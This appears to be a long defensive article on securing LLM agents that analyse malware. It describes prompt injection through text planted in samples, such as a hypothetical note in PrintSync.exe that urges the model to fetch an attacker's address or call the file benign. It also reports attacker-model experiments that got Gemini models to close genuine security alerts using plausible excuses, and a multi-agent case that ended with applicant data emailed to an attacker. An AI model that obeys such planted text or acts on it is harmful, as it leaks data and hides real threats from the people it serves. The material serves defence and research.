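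The researchers did not test the new prompt on harmless files, so it is unknown how often it would wrongly flag them. A prompt that made Gemini call every file malicious would have scored perfectly on these 35 samples and been useless in practice. The new prompt might be especially likely to flag real security products, because they contain true statements much like the false ones in ALIBI. Models already misjudge some legitimate tools, as VirusTotal's false alarm about the Hopper decompiler showed.

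*MARS* reports figures for harmless files, but they can't settle this question. Choi gave six models a prompt that marked text from the file as untrusted and told them not to follow instructions in it. When the models gave a verdict directly, they called 0.3% to 18.5% of 297 harmless Windows programs and 0% to 3.3% of 300 harmless Linux programs suspicious or malicious. Choi did not repeat the test without the warning, so we can't tell how many of these false alarms it caused. The prompt also differed from the one in *ALIBI*, which told the model to doubt a file's description of itself.

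The same study tested fixed changes to the evidence from 182 files, half of them malicious, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma4-31B and GLM-5.2. It counted a verdict of either suspicious or malicious as an alert, so a change between the two was not a loss. When the models gave direct verdicts, adding harmless-looking material lowered the share of malware that raised an alert by 4.4 percentage points. Adding text that resembled instructions caused no clear loss. Removing some of the usual warning signs, such as web addresses, lowered that share by 10 points.

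These effects are much smaller than ALIBI's, but the additions were also simpler. Choi inserted them into the extracted evidence instead of building a coherent story into each program. The result suggests that crude additions have little effect on direct verdicts.

Averages can hide a serious weakness in one model. In another arm of the experiment, the models listed claims about each file, and a fixed formula turned the claims into a verdict. The instruction-like text lowered the average detection rate by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. But Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped flagging 28 of the 44 malicious files it had flagged before, while Gemma4-31B stopped flagging 5 of 75 and GLM-5.2 none of 64. Gains on other files offset most of these losses in the average. A fixed formula doesn't protect the verdict if planted text can change the claims that go into it.

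Even with a different prompt, the model must still judge whether the claims in a file are true. Choi and colleagues propose having other software do some of this checking, for instance by verifying that the claimed vendor signed the file. They did not build or test such a system.

### Tests on newer models

Models newer than those in *ALIBI* are already in use, and they are better at analyzing programs. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), a reverse-engineering benchmark, includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On its malware tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded on the first attempt 82.1% of the time when the prompt explained how malware clean-up was graded. This score measures skill on difficult programs, and a false explanation may still mislead a skilled model.

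*TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), a study of malware triage with newer Gemini models, leaves the same gap. It compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but assumes that nobody is trying to manipulate the models, though it acknowledges that instructions in decompiled code can manipulate them. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of ALIBI on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

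The closest evidence comes from a test on security alerts, which warn of suspicious activity on a company's computers. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company and asked Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to close false alarms before they reached an analyst. The attacker could write some of the text in an alert, such as a command line or the stated reason for an action. Canale instructed the models in the prompt to treat every field as untrusted data.

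Fixed instructions such as "classify as benign" led Flash-Lite to close only one attack case and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then used another model as the attacker. It wrote a text, saw only whether the alert was closed, and tried again. Flash-Lite wrongly closed 19 of 46 attack cases before any manipulation. The attacker got it to close 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts.

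The attacks worked less often on Gemini 4. It closed 4 of 28 attack cases without manipulation, and the attacker's first attempt led it to close 17% of the remaining 24. Allowing up to four attempts did not raise that figure. As in *ALIBI*, plausible reasons worked better than orders. The successful texts were excuses, such as a claim that the site's engineers had authorised a debugging program for an urgent repair.

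A rule outside the model cut the attacker's success against Gemini 4 from 17% to 8%, or from about four cases to two. The rule allowed the model to close an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the system's own risk score was below 0.9.

Canale also tested the attacker against a complete detection system, which sent high-risk alerts directly to analysts, bypassing the model. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of seven attacks, but each attack had also raised another alert that the attacker could not influence, so analysts would still have seen all seven. A malware file in triage may receive only one verdict, with no second alert to correct a mistake.

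## What can a sample reach through the model's tools?

The damage a misled agent can do depends on what its tools can reach. The table lists the tools an analysis agent may have and the harm each could cause if text in a sample misled the model.

| Tool | Why an analyst wants it | What a misled model could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Read a function or a list of strings | To see what the program does | It overlooks the malicious code and gives a false verdict |
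| Rename a variable or add a comment | To make decompiled code readable | A false name misleads the next reader |
| Open a file | To examine a second program that came with the sample | It reads files from other cases or the analyst's own documents |
| Unpack | To recover code that the attacker compressed or encrypted | The unpacker fills the disk, overwrites files or runs part of the sample |
| Run a script or shell command | To decode data or automate a search | Anything that the account running the script may do |
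| Execute the sample | To observe its behaviour | The malware infects the machine and attacks others that it can reach |
| Use the network | To look up an address or download the malware's next stage | The attacker learns of the analysis, receives data or supplies more misleading text |

Renaming a function can have effects that outlast the conversation, because IDA keeps new names and comments in a database, which analysts save and share. Suppose the model relies on the product name in PrintSync.exe and gives the name "check_guard_licence" to a function that copies saved passwords. An analyst who opens the database a week later sees a plausible name and has no reason to suspect that it came from a planted string.

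A tool for opening files can give the model access to more than the sample. Ida-pro-mcp, a community-made MCP server for IDA Pro, can start without a file and open any that the model names later. According to its documentation, *IDA Pro MCP*, it can also list other copies of IDA running on the same computer and attach to the files open in them. An agent examining PrintSync.exe could therefore read or relabel code from another investigation.

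Malware analysis often needs the riskier tools. In *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), from the security company G DATA, an analyst gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an Office document containing a small piece of malicious code. The model searched the extracted files for the address of the next download and found nothing, because the code assembles the address only as it runs. It found the address after the analyst told it to emulate the code, which means running it in software that imitates a computer. With a harder sample, the analyst had spent about six hours working out how to decrypt the hidden files, while Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.1 each took about 30 minutes to write a working script. An agent limited to reading functions would be safer, but it couldn't have completed either task.

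### Script runners and shells

Most tools in an MCP server do one thing, such as decompile a function. A script runner or a shell runs whatever code or command it is given, so adding one can undo the limits on all the other tools.

Ida-pro-mcp has dozens of narrow tools and a separate group that controls IDA's debugger, which can run the sample. It hides the debugger tools until the user adds a setting to the server's address. Another tool, py_eval, runs any Python code inside IDA. As of October 2026, the documentation lists py_eval among the ordinary tools and mentions no setting needed to enable it.

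Python can read files, start programs and connect to the internet, with the same permissions as the copy of IDA that runs it. A model with py_eval can therefore execute a sample without the debugger, using a line of Python, on any computer where the file would normally run. It can also follow the note in PrintSync.exe without a web tool, because Python can fetch the address. An analyst who searched the tool list for a debugger or a browser would find neither, and might wrongly conclude that the agent can't run malware or go online.

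*IDA Pro MCP Fusion*, a modified version of the project, disables arbitrary Python execution and the tools that change a database unless the user enables them. It also includes a read-only profile, but the model can still open files under it.

Written descriptions of the defaults can be out of date. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, has a copy of ida-pro-mcp's developer notes from March 2026. According to the notes, a command-line option enables "unsafe" debugger functions, and the installer approves all other functions in advance, which would include Python execution. But the installer's code, also on Glama, has no such option and approves nothing in advance. The only reliable check is to look at the tools the installed server offers, and to look again after each update, since developers can add a tool by writing a single function.

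The same code can also spread authority to other AI programs. When the user asks it to install the server, it searches the computer for more than 20 such programs, including Claude, Cursor and Codex, and adds the server to each one it finds. An assistant that the analyst uses for ordinary programming could then also run Python inside IDA. The project no longer recommends this installation method.

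Its author now recommends the official MCP server from Hex-Rays, the company that makes IDA, but switching does not remove the script runner. Hex-Rays advertises a "Code Mode" that reduces token use by about 20%. The documentation of a related Hex-Rays library, *IDA Nexus*, describes running Python as the main way for other software to work with an IDA database.

Teams replace many narrow tools with code execution mostly to save tokens. The narrow tools' descriptions and results fill up the prompt, whereas a script can perform many steps and return only the answer. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) replaces a long list of tool descriptions with one Python tool for this reason. In *Claude Code skills for IDA*, a discussion on the Hex-Rays forum, one participant prefers to let the model write code because this often allows longer or cheaper sessions. A team that makes this change may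 not notice that it has also given the model access to files and the network.

How much more a sample can reach through a script runner depends on where the runner runs. According to Hex-Rays' *Agentic IDA with idalib*, the official server can attach to a database the analyst already has open in IDA, or start a separate copy of IDA without a window. If it attaches to the open database, the model's Python runs on the analyst's computer, but a separate copy can run on a machine that contains nothing else of value.

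Zeltser, in *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux*, describes an MCP server for REMnux, a Linux toolkit with more than 200 programs for malware analysis. One of the server's tools recommends programs without running them, while another, run_tool, executes any command. Zeltser added some safeguards against prompt injection but calls the isolation of the virtual machine or container "the primary security boundary". A shell on an empty machine can be less dangerous than a tool that opens files on a laptop full of company documents.

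The program that runs the agent may have its own tools, which no MCP server lists. Claude Code, for instance, can run commands on the computer where it is installed. If an analyst connects it to REMnux from a work laptop, a misled model could act on the laptop as well as on REMnux.

### Fixed scripts instead of interactive tools

A model can help analyze a sample without operating the analysis software. SentinelLABS built an automated system that analyzes macOS malware with radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja and IDA Pro, and chose fixed "bridge scripts" over MCP to connect these programs to its models. According to SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine*, each script runs one program without its graphical interface and saves everything it extracts to a text file, including strings, imports, function signatures and cross-references in the code. The models then compare and challenge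 one another's findings from these files.

SentinelLABS gives two reasons for its choice, speed and completeness. A model that works through MCP may need 15 to 50 sequential calls to analyze a single function, and the system runs up to seven model sessions per sample, so the delays and costs would add up. The model also will not find the decryption routine if it never makes a call to look up where the code uses a certain encryption constant, whereas a script extracts the same information every time.

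Using such a script also leaves the model with fewer choices that a sample could influence, though SentinelLABS does not give this as a reason. If PrintSync.exe went through the script, its note to the AI would end up in the text file, but IDA would already have finished its work by the time the model read it. The note could still lead the model to a wrong conclusion, but it couldn't make IDA open another file or run Python.

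This benefit is an inference, and it holds only if the model has no other way to act. SentinelLABS's agents run on OpenClaw, a general agent framework, and each one runs its own analysis program. If an agent starts its bridge script through a shell, a misled model could also use the shell to run other commands. The full benefit requires ordinary software to run the scripts and give the model only the resulting text.

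A fixed script rules out interactive exploration, as SentinelLABS acknowledges, so it can't follow an unexpected lead. With G DATA's Office document, for example, a script that listed strings but never emulated the code would not have produced the missing address. Full extraction also creates a lot of text, which makes it easier for an attacker to hide a few important lines. The output from IDA alone can take an agent past 100,000 tokens.

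Scripts can also fail without anyone noticing. The first versions of SentinelLABS's scripts printed "Analysis complete" even when IDA had failed to load the sample, and the model then produced nonsense from an empty file. The team changed the scripts to stop and report an error.

A company could combine the two methods, using fixed scripts for the many samples in triage and interactive tools for the few that an analyst examines in person. SentinelLABS considers MCP suited to an analyst working alongside a model. The analyst could begin with read-only tools and add emulation or a script runner when the sample requires it.

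### Attacks on the analysis software

A sample can also attack the analyst's software directly, without misleading a model. Decompilers and disassemblers have to interpret complicated files made by attackers, and a bug in these tools can let a file take control of the program reading it.

*CVE-2026-4946* (2026), by the security research group AHA!, describes such a flaw in Ghidra. The program lets analysts write comments containing links that run commands. Before version 12.0.3, it also accepted such links in comments it had generated from a sample's text. An attacker could therefore put text in a sample that Ghidra would display as an ordinary-looking link. If an analyst clicked it, the attacker's command would run on the analyst's computer without a warning. AHA! rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. Ghidra's developers fixed it on 19 February 2026.

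The mistake resembles prompt injection, because Ghidra treated text from the sample as if it had come from the user. But this flaw had a complete fix, since Ghidra's developers could change the code that decides which comments may contain commands. The attack also required someone to click a link, so it mainly endangered people who opened the sample in Ghidra's window, rather than agents that read Ghidra's output as text.

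In *All Your Reverse Engineering Tools Are Belong to US*, Lam and Nguyen (2026) of the security company Calif report using AI models to find flaws in several analysis programs. Two of these flaws, in radare2, the disassembler that r2ai connects to a model, let a crafted file run commands on the analyst's computer. The developers fixed the first on the day they learned of it, but incompletely. Lam and Nguyen reported the second two days after the first, and the developers fixed it immediately too.

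As of 21 April 2026, Calif had also reported another flaw in Ghidra and sent its developers a patch. It was withholding the details of flaws in IDA Pro and in Sidekick, an AI assistant for Binary Ninja. Calif's later article, *Using IDA to Find Bugs in IDA (with Claude)*, reports that Hex-Rays fixed the IDA flaw in version 9.3sp2. An attacker could exploit that flaw through an IDA database, so analysts should be as careful with a database from a stranger as with a sample. Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.5 Is Here* announces a newer version.

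Limiting the model's tools does little against these attacks, because even an agent that can only decompile functions makes the decompiler read the whole hostile file. Installing updates promptly fixes known flaws, but AI models now help people find new ones quickly. The incomplete radare2 fix shows that even a fully updated program may remain vulnerable. The machine running these programs therefore has to be set up to contain the damage when one of them fails.

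### The isolation an agent needs

A misled model, a script runner or flawed software can each let an attacker's code run on the machine that holds the sample. It is safest to assume that this will happen eventually, so the machine should be disposable and hold nothing an attacker could use. Analysts normally use a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete or return to a saved state. Deleting or resetting it after every sample also prevents one sample from tampering with the analysis of the next.

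A sandbox built into a script runner is a weaker barrier. Red Hat ran model-written code in Pyodide, a version of Python made for web browsers. A browser confines such code, but Red Hat ran Pyodide in Node.js, where its engineers found that the code could reach files, the network and stored access keys. They then fixed the fault. *PYSEC-2026-2628*, an entry in the public OSV database of software flaws, describes the same weakness in another Python tool for MCP, where the code could also change how the MCP server behaved. Such a sandbox is useful as an extra layer inside a disposable machine.

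The machine holding the sample should contain no stored passwords or access keys, since any script could read them, but the agent needs a key for its AI service. In G DATA's lab, the AI programs run on the same REMnux machine as the static-analysis tools, so a flaw in one of those tools could expose the login. Portland State University's *Using the REMnux MCP Server with Claude Code* instead describes running the AI program on another machine and connecting it to REMnux through the MCP server, so that the sample stays on REMnux and only text leaves it. The other machine should not be the analyst's everyday computer unless the analyst switches off the AI program's own tools for running commands and reading files.

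The sample should be read-only, with its hash recorded at the start. Otherwise a script could alter or replace the file, and the report would describe a different program from the one received. Analysis tools still need to write databases and unpacked files, but they can keep these in a separate folder.

The analysis machine should have only the outbound network access the work requires. If the AI program runs elsewhere, the analysis machine may need no internet access. Without it, neither a web tool nor py_eval could fetch the address in PrintSync.exe. If the AI program runs on the analysis machine, a firewall can allow connections to the AI service and block all others, including those to the company's other computers. The model could still send data from the sample over the permitted connection.

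The Hex-Rays tutorial *Malware analysis with Claude Code and idalib* has much looser settings. Claude Code works in a cloud sandbox, which keeps the sample off the analyst's computer. But the sandbox has full network access and holds a Hex-Rays key that any script can read. Little can go wrong in the tutorial because it uses a well-known teaching sample. If an analyst copied the settings for an unknown sample, a misled model could steal the key and send it out over the network. Analysts can avoid this by installing IDA first, then removing the key and closing the network before adding the sample.

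Running the sample requires a second machine. G DATA's analyst uses a Windows virtual machine whose only network connection is an internal one to REMnux. The model controls the virtual machine from REMnux with a debugger and a remote command line. The model can run almost anything there, but the malware can reach very little. The internal connection is the remaining weak point, because REMnux has internet access. A firewall should let REMnux start connections to the Windows machine but block any that the Windows machine tries to start.

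This level of isolation is affordable. The analyst set up the lab in a weekend on a laptop about 12 years old. Its 16 GB of memory was too little to run the Windows machine and Ghidra at the same time, so the analyst recommends at least 32 GB.

Isolating the analysis machine can't contain the effects of a tool whose purpose is to change something elsewhere. For example, if a sample misled CrowdStrike's agent into blocking a server that a company depends on, the analysis machine would be unharmed, but the company would lose the service. The person or rule that approves the tool call has to prevent that.

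## Who decides whether a tool call runs?

A tool call is only a request, and the software that carries it out can first check it against permissions the analyst has already granted. The model can propose any action, but it does not decide whether the action runs.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued for this kind of control in December 2025 because prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A "confused deputy" is a program tricked into acting for someone who has fewer permissions than it does. Security engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers can only make prompt injection rarer and less damaging. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

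A team should therefore judge each tool as if the attacker could use it directly. David C also cites a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Taken literally, this would leave a malware analysis agent with no tools, since nobody would knowingly give any to a malware author. A workable version is to consider what the malware author could do with each tool on an empty, isolated machine. Decompiling a function there does little harm, but fetching a web page reaches the outside world.

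### From request to decision

Tool Authorization, one of the RARE-Guard controls that Santos-Grueiro describes, decides whether a tool call runs. The model must submit a typed request instead of free text, with fixed fields for the tool, arguments within set bounds, the purpose and the identifiers of the observations behind the request. To decompile a function, for example, the model might give the function's address and a maximum output length, and cite the string that made the function look interesting.

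Ordinary software then checks whether the tool is on the allowed list, whether the arguments have the right format, whether the analyst has granted permission for the action, and whether the action stays within limits on resources such as time and disk space. The software refuses requests for a raw shell, for programs or network destinations that the attacker chose, and for actions with unlimited side effects. A script runner such as py_eval would be hard to fit into this scheme, because permission to "run Python" doesn't specify what the code will do.

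A tool call's stated purpose can't count as permission, because the model writes it and a misled model can write a sensible one. The cited observations are more reliable, because the software looks them up in a table the model can't edit, and it rejects unknown identifiers. But a misled model could still cite a harmless string and leave out the one that influenced it. The decision should therefore depend on what the analyst permitted. The purpose and citations can help explain how the request arose.

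Someone has to write the permissions before the analysis begins. *AgentCap* (2026), a similar system for general-purpose agents, shows one way to do this. It links each tool to an action, a resource and a short list of tasks that may use it, and marks the arguments that affect security. Its developers wrote these rules from the tools' descriptions and the users' tasks, then froze them before testing. The rules don't look for malicious wording, so swapping angle brackets for square ones, which defeated Crawford and McClure's simpler filter, would not affect them.

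### The web address in PrintSync.exe

Suppose the agent reads the note in PrintSync.exe and proposes to fetch the web address for "updated guidance". The table compares that request with an identical one made after the analyst has decided to allow it.

| Check | After the model reads the note | After the analyst gives permission |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool on the list? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the arguments have the right format? | Yes, the web address is valid | Yes |
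| Has the analyst permitted this? | No | Yes, one download from this address |
| Is it within the resource limits? | Yes, it is one small page | Yes |
| Decision | Refuse | Run |

Many teams would stop the request at the first check, since triage seldom needs a download tool. This team included one because malware often downloads its next stage, so the request passes. It also passes the format check, because the attacker's address is well formed. It then fails because the analyst asked only what the program does and permitted no downloads. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and can continue decompiling.

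The refused call is also evidence that the note influenced the model, since only the note gave it a reason to fetch that address. The analyst should be wary of everything else the model concluded in that session, and might repeat the analysis with the note removed.

If the analyst still wants to know what the server sends, they can permit one download of limited size from that exact address, on a separate machine whose connection doesn't identify the company. The model submits the same request, and this time it runs. The downloaded page is more text from the attacker. If it points to a second address, the first permission doesn't cover it.

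A looser permission, such as "download whatever the program would download", would let the malware's author choose the destination. That may be acceptable on a machine built for the purpose, but the analyst should be aware of it.

### What RARE-Bench measured

Santos-Grueiro tested these controls in July 2026 with RARE-Bench, a benchmark made from small, harmless Linux programs. Each program has a clean version, a version with misleading text and a control version with harmless extra text. Automated tests confirm that all three give the same results on a fixed set of inputs. The benchmark tests for one mistake that concerns tool authority, obeying text from the program, and two that don't: accepting that text as proof of a claim and storing it as an established fact.

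The work consists of three studies:

| Study | Programs | Models | Responses | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30 | 4 | 11,520 | Compare four ways of presenting a program to a model |
| Controlled | 20 | 2 | 528 | Test individual controls, with the programs and rules fixed in advance |
| Workflow | 16 | 2 | 688 | Repeat the tests with output from Ghidra and two similar tools |

In the controlled study, marking the program's text as data reduced the models' unsafe proposals from 35 of 40 cases to 15. The authorisation check blocked all 15. When the analyst made the matching request, the check allowed it in all 40 cases.

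A perfect score means less here than it would for a detector, because a fixed rule that excludes an action will exclude it every time. The 15 refusals mainly confirm that the software applied its rule correctly. The 40 approvals show that it did not stop the unsafe requests simply by refusing everything. But the test did not include an attacker who studies the rules and looks for something harmful that they allow.

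Permission also doesn't guarantee a good analysis. The check allowed all 40 cases where the analyst made the request, but the models completed the task correctly in only 8 of them, so the other 32 failed for some other reason.

In the workflow study, the models could run tools, but neither proposed the unsafe action, so the study can't show how well the check stops an attack on a working agent. The check allowed the analyst's matching request in all 32 sessions, and the software carried it out. Only 6 of those sessions ended with a correct report, compared with 31 of 32 for the clean programs.

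The broad study is another reason not to rely on presentation alone. Its most heavily protected prompt combined stronger instructions, structured records, removal of instruction-like text and a check on the model's answer. With this prompt, the models still accepted the planted instruction or claim in 28 of 480 cases, compared with 38 without safeguards. A prompt with only the stronger instructions did about as well at producing answers that were both correct and safe (347 cases against 344).

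All the programs were synthetic and far simpler than real malware, and the two main studies used only two models. A newer model might propose the unsafe action more or less often than these did. The refusal results should apply better to other models, because the check doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### Designs that track untrusted data

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that limiting an agent's authority without accounting for untrusted influence solves only part of the problem. For instance, an analyst might permit the agent to email a report, but the recipient's address might come from the sample. Information-flow control deals with this by labeling data and carrying the labels along as the agent uses it.

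*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, with a second label for who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Before a tool call with serious consequences, FIDES checks the labels on the call and its arguments. It refuses the call if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to make it.

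If applied simply, this rule would leave an agent unable to do much, because everything after the first untrusted file would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables. The main model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. When its next step depends on the contents, it can query a second model, which has no tools. The system can restrict the answer to yes or no, which makes it hard for an injected instruction to reach the main model. The main model may then act on that answer, although an attacker could still cause a wrong "yes".

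Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent using GPT-4o, and never once the system enforced its rules. The cost was a lower share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Unprotected agent | Same agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
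|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of what the simple rules had lost, except in travel, where those rules seldom interfered with tasks. It did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models are now old, but *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also found a large drop in task completion with GPT-4o. An agent with a filter on its tools completed 83.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and adding FIDES's rules reduced this to 33.2%. With a different set of rules, based on where data came from, the agent completed 62.5%.

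CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is stricter. Its main model writes a complete Python program from the user's request before any untrusted data arrives (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). A second model without tools processes the data, while the software running the program tracks where each value came from and checks it at every tool call. Text in a file can influence which of the planned branches the program follows, but it can't add a step.

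Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, in a test on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

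Some of CaMeL's security comes from agents that do very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and counted 5,581 attack cases in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls. Stopping that early protects an agent from most attacks but also makes it useless. A stronger model might write better programs for CaMeL, so these counts reflect the model as much as the design.

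#### Would they suit malware analysis?

None of these tests involved malware, which is probably a harder case because almost everything the agent reads is untrusted and each step depends on what the last one found. An agent following a plan written in advance could list the strings in PrintSync.exe, decompile the functions that use them and ask the second model for a summary, but it couldn't respond to a decryption routine that nobody had foreseen. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) found that defences with a fixed plan completed almost no work on open-ended tasks.

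A compromise is to let the model read the sample and choose freely among tools whose effects stay on the isolated machine. Only actions that reach outside the machine would need a decision that the sample cannot influence. FIDES similarly applies its strict rules only to tool calls with serious consequences. For a single agent analyzing a single file, this would be close to Santos-Grueiro's authorisation check, with less need to track every value.

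Tracking matters more when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. One agent read a database containing a planted instruction. A coordinating agent then copied the summary into its request to the third agent, which sent messages. The third agent trusted the whole request and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

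The team fixed this by giving agents a separate channel for untrusted data. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channel. A malware team faces the same risk if one agent describes a sample and another acts on the description. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which compares CaMeL with a formally verified design, reports further gaps in CaMeL's defences.

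### When a permitted action does harm

An authorisation check can only refuse what its rules exclude. For example, an agent might have standing permission to block servers that malware uses. An attacker could put the address of the company's payroll provider into a sample, beside code that opens network connections, and the agent might then propose to block that address. The check would allow the request because the tool is on the permitted list, the address is valid and the analyst has permitted this kind of action. The block would then stop the company from paying its staff.

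The model may act on the address even if it recognises that the address came from the sample. *MetaPI* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, reports that an agent can recognise text as external and still act on a malicious value in it. Rules therefore have to cover the values passed to tools as well as the tools themselves. The company could list servers that the agent may never block, make every block expire after an hour, or require a sandbox record showing that the sample contacted the server. An attacker could get around the last rule by making the malware contact an innocent server.

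Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read files from other cases and fetch web pages could send confidential text to the attacker's server by including it in a web address. *AgentCap* has rules that stop an agent from holding such a pair at the same time.

Sometimes an action's purpose becomes clear only later. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a software project. One step is to add a script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the code. Many projects have such scripts, so refusing them all would block legitimate work. The researchers' system, Kairos, keeps the new file in a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. When the script tries to send a private key to an outside server, Kairos blocks the attempt, and a second model or a person can then discard the file.

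On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. It completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as an unprotected agent. A strict version that refused every doubtful action completed only 42.7%, with no clear gain in security. Kairos monitors files and network traffic at the edge of a virtual machine, so it also covers whatever a script does, which could make a tool like py_eval easier to control.

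Delaying the decision wouldn't help with the note in PrintSync.exe, though. The agent needs the page before it can continue, so Kairos has to decide before sending the request. By the time anything suspicious happened, the attacker would already know about the analysis. The second model also reads text from the attacker and may be misled, so Kairos consults it only on actions that the fixed rules leave open.

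None of these controls protects the verdict. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious email could make FIDES's second model return an empty summary, and Hempel and colleagues exclude harm done by an agent's written answer. A model that attributes PrintSync.exe to Merrow Endpoint Guard can label the file benign without using any tool. If the company's software automatically releases files with a benign verdict, the verdict has the same effect as a tool call and needs its own check.

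### Approval prompts

One safeguard is to have a person approve each action, as r2ai does. At the pace of Cisco Talos's session with IDA Pro, that person would have had to make a decision about every seven seconds. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without thinking.

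Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals different agents needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. An agent that asked only when an action broke a rule needed 32 with simple label rules and 19 with FIDES, and completed about the same share of tasks. Another version, Prudentia, gives the model the rules in advance so that it can plan actions that don't break them. It needed about a third as many approvals as the first agent.

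These experiments assume that the person approves every legitimate action and stops every malicious one. They measure how often an agent interrupts the person, but not how well the person judges the request.

Prudentia also lets the user declare a document trustworthy. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten actions. An analyst shouldn't endorse text from a suspected malware sample. They can reduce approval requests more safely by approving a limited group of actions in advance, such as emulating any function in the file for up to a minute without network access.

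The wording of the remaining prompts matters because a misled model may write it and make a request sound routine, as in "Fetch updated guidance to complete the report?" Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from, using labels that an attacker can't change. For PrintSync.exe, the software could display: "Connect to this address? It appears only in text inside the sample, and no analyst has requested it."

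## Which sample data may be sent to an AI service?

An approval check limits a model's actions but doesn't control which data it receives. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so every extract in the prompt leaves the company before the model proposes a tool call, even when the sample contains nothing meant to mislead the model.

### Private data in samples

Malware can contain information about its victim. An attacker who has already broken into a company may build a program for that company alone, with internal server addresses and a stolen password in the code. An infected document may be a genuine contract to which the attacker added a malicious script. Malware may also leave a file of stolen data on the computer, and an analyst may collect that file along with the program.

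A suspicious file can also turn out to be harmless, and then the analyst may have sent a colleague's work or the company's code to an outsider. The Israeli security company Otorio found sensitive project files on VirusTotal, according to CDRinfo's *Malware Samples Logged by VirusTotal Virus Scanner Could Be Used Cyber Attacks*. Somebody also accidentally uploaded a list of about 5,600 VirusTotal customers. Boyd notes in *Accidental VirusTotal upload is a valuable reminder* that the list identified people at the NSA, the FBI and Britain's Ministry of Defence.

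The analyst's question can reveal as much as the extract. An analyst who asks "Is this what hit our Leeds office on Monday?" discloses an incident that the company may not have announced.

How much a company discloses depends on what it sends:

| What the company sends | What it discloses |
|---|---|
| Hash | That somebody is interested in this exact file, but none of its contents |
| Selected strings | Whatever they contain, such as names, addresses and passwords |
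| Decompiled functions | How part of the program works, including proprietary methods if the program is legitimate |
| Sandbox report | The program's behaviour, often with user names, computer names, network traffic and screenshots |
| Whole file | Everything, including hidden data that the analyst has not found yet |

Software may send more than the analyst expects. In automatic mode, r2ai by default includes a list of all the sample's functions in every request. Apvrille and Nakov suggest listing only the relevant ones, mainly to save money, which would also disclose less. r2ai doesn't send the file itself, but the model could write a script that prints the file's bytes. If the analyst approved the script, its output would go into the next request.

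### Storage and training

The connection to a hosted model is encrypted, but the provider has to decrypt the text to process it. What happens to the text afterwards depends mostly on the type of account.

Free and consumer accounts offer the least protection. An April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allows Google to use content from unpaid services to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it. Anthropic keeps consumer chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them, according to its *How long do you store my data*. This also applies to Claude Code when an analyst signs in with a personal account, so two analysts using the same program on the same sample can be under different terms.

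Business terms are stricter about training. OpenAI's *Your data* states that since March 2023 the company has not trained its models on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes a similar commitment, as does Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* for paid use.

A provider that promises not to train on data may still store it. Providers normally keep prompts for a while to check for misuse, but some customers can arrange **zero data retention**, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor answers. The table shows the main terms as of late 2026. The figures for Google come from the page above, Google's *Abuse monitoring*, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* and *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

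| Service | Normal storage of prompts | With zero retention | What the provider may still keep |
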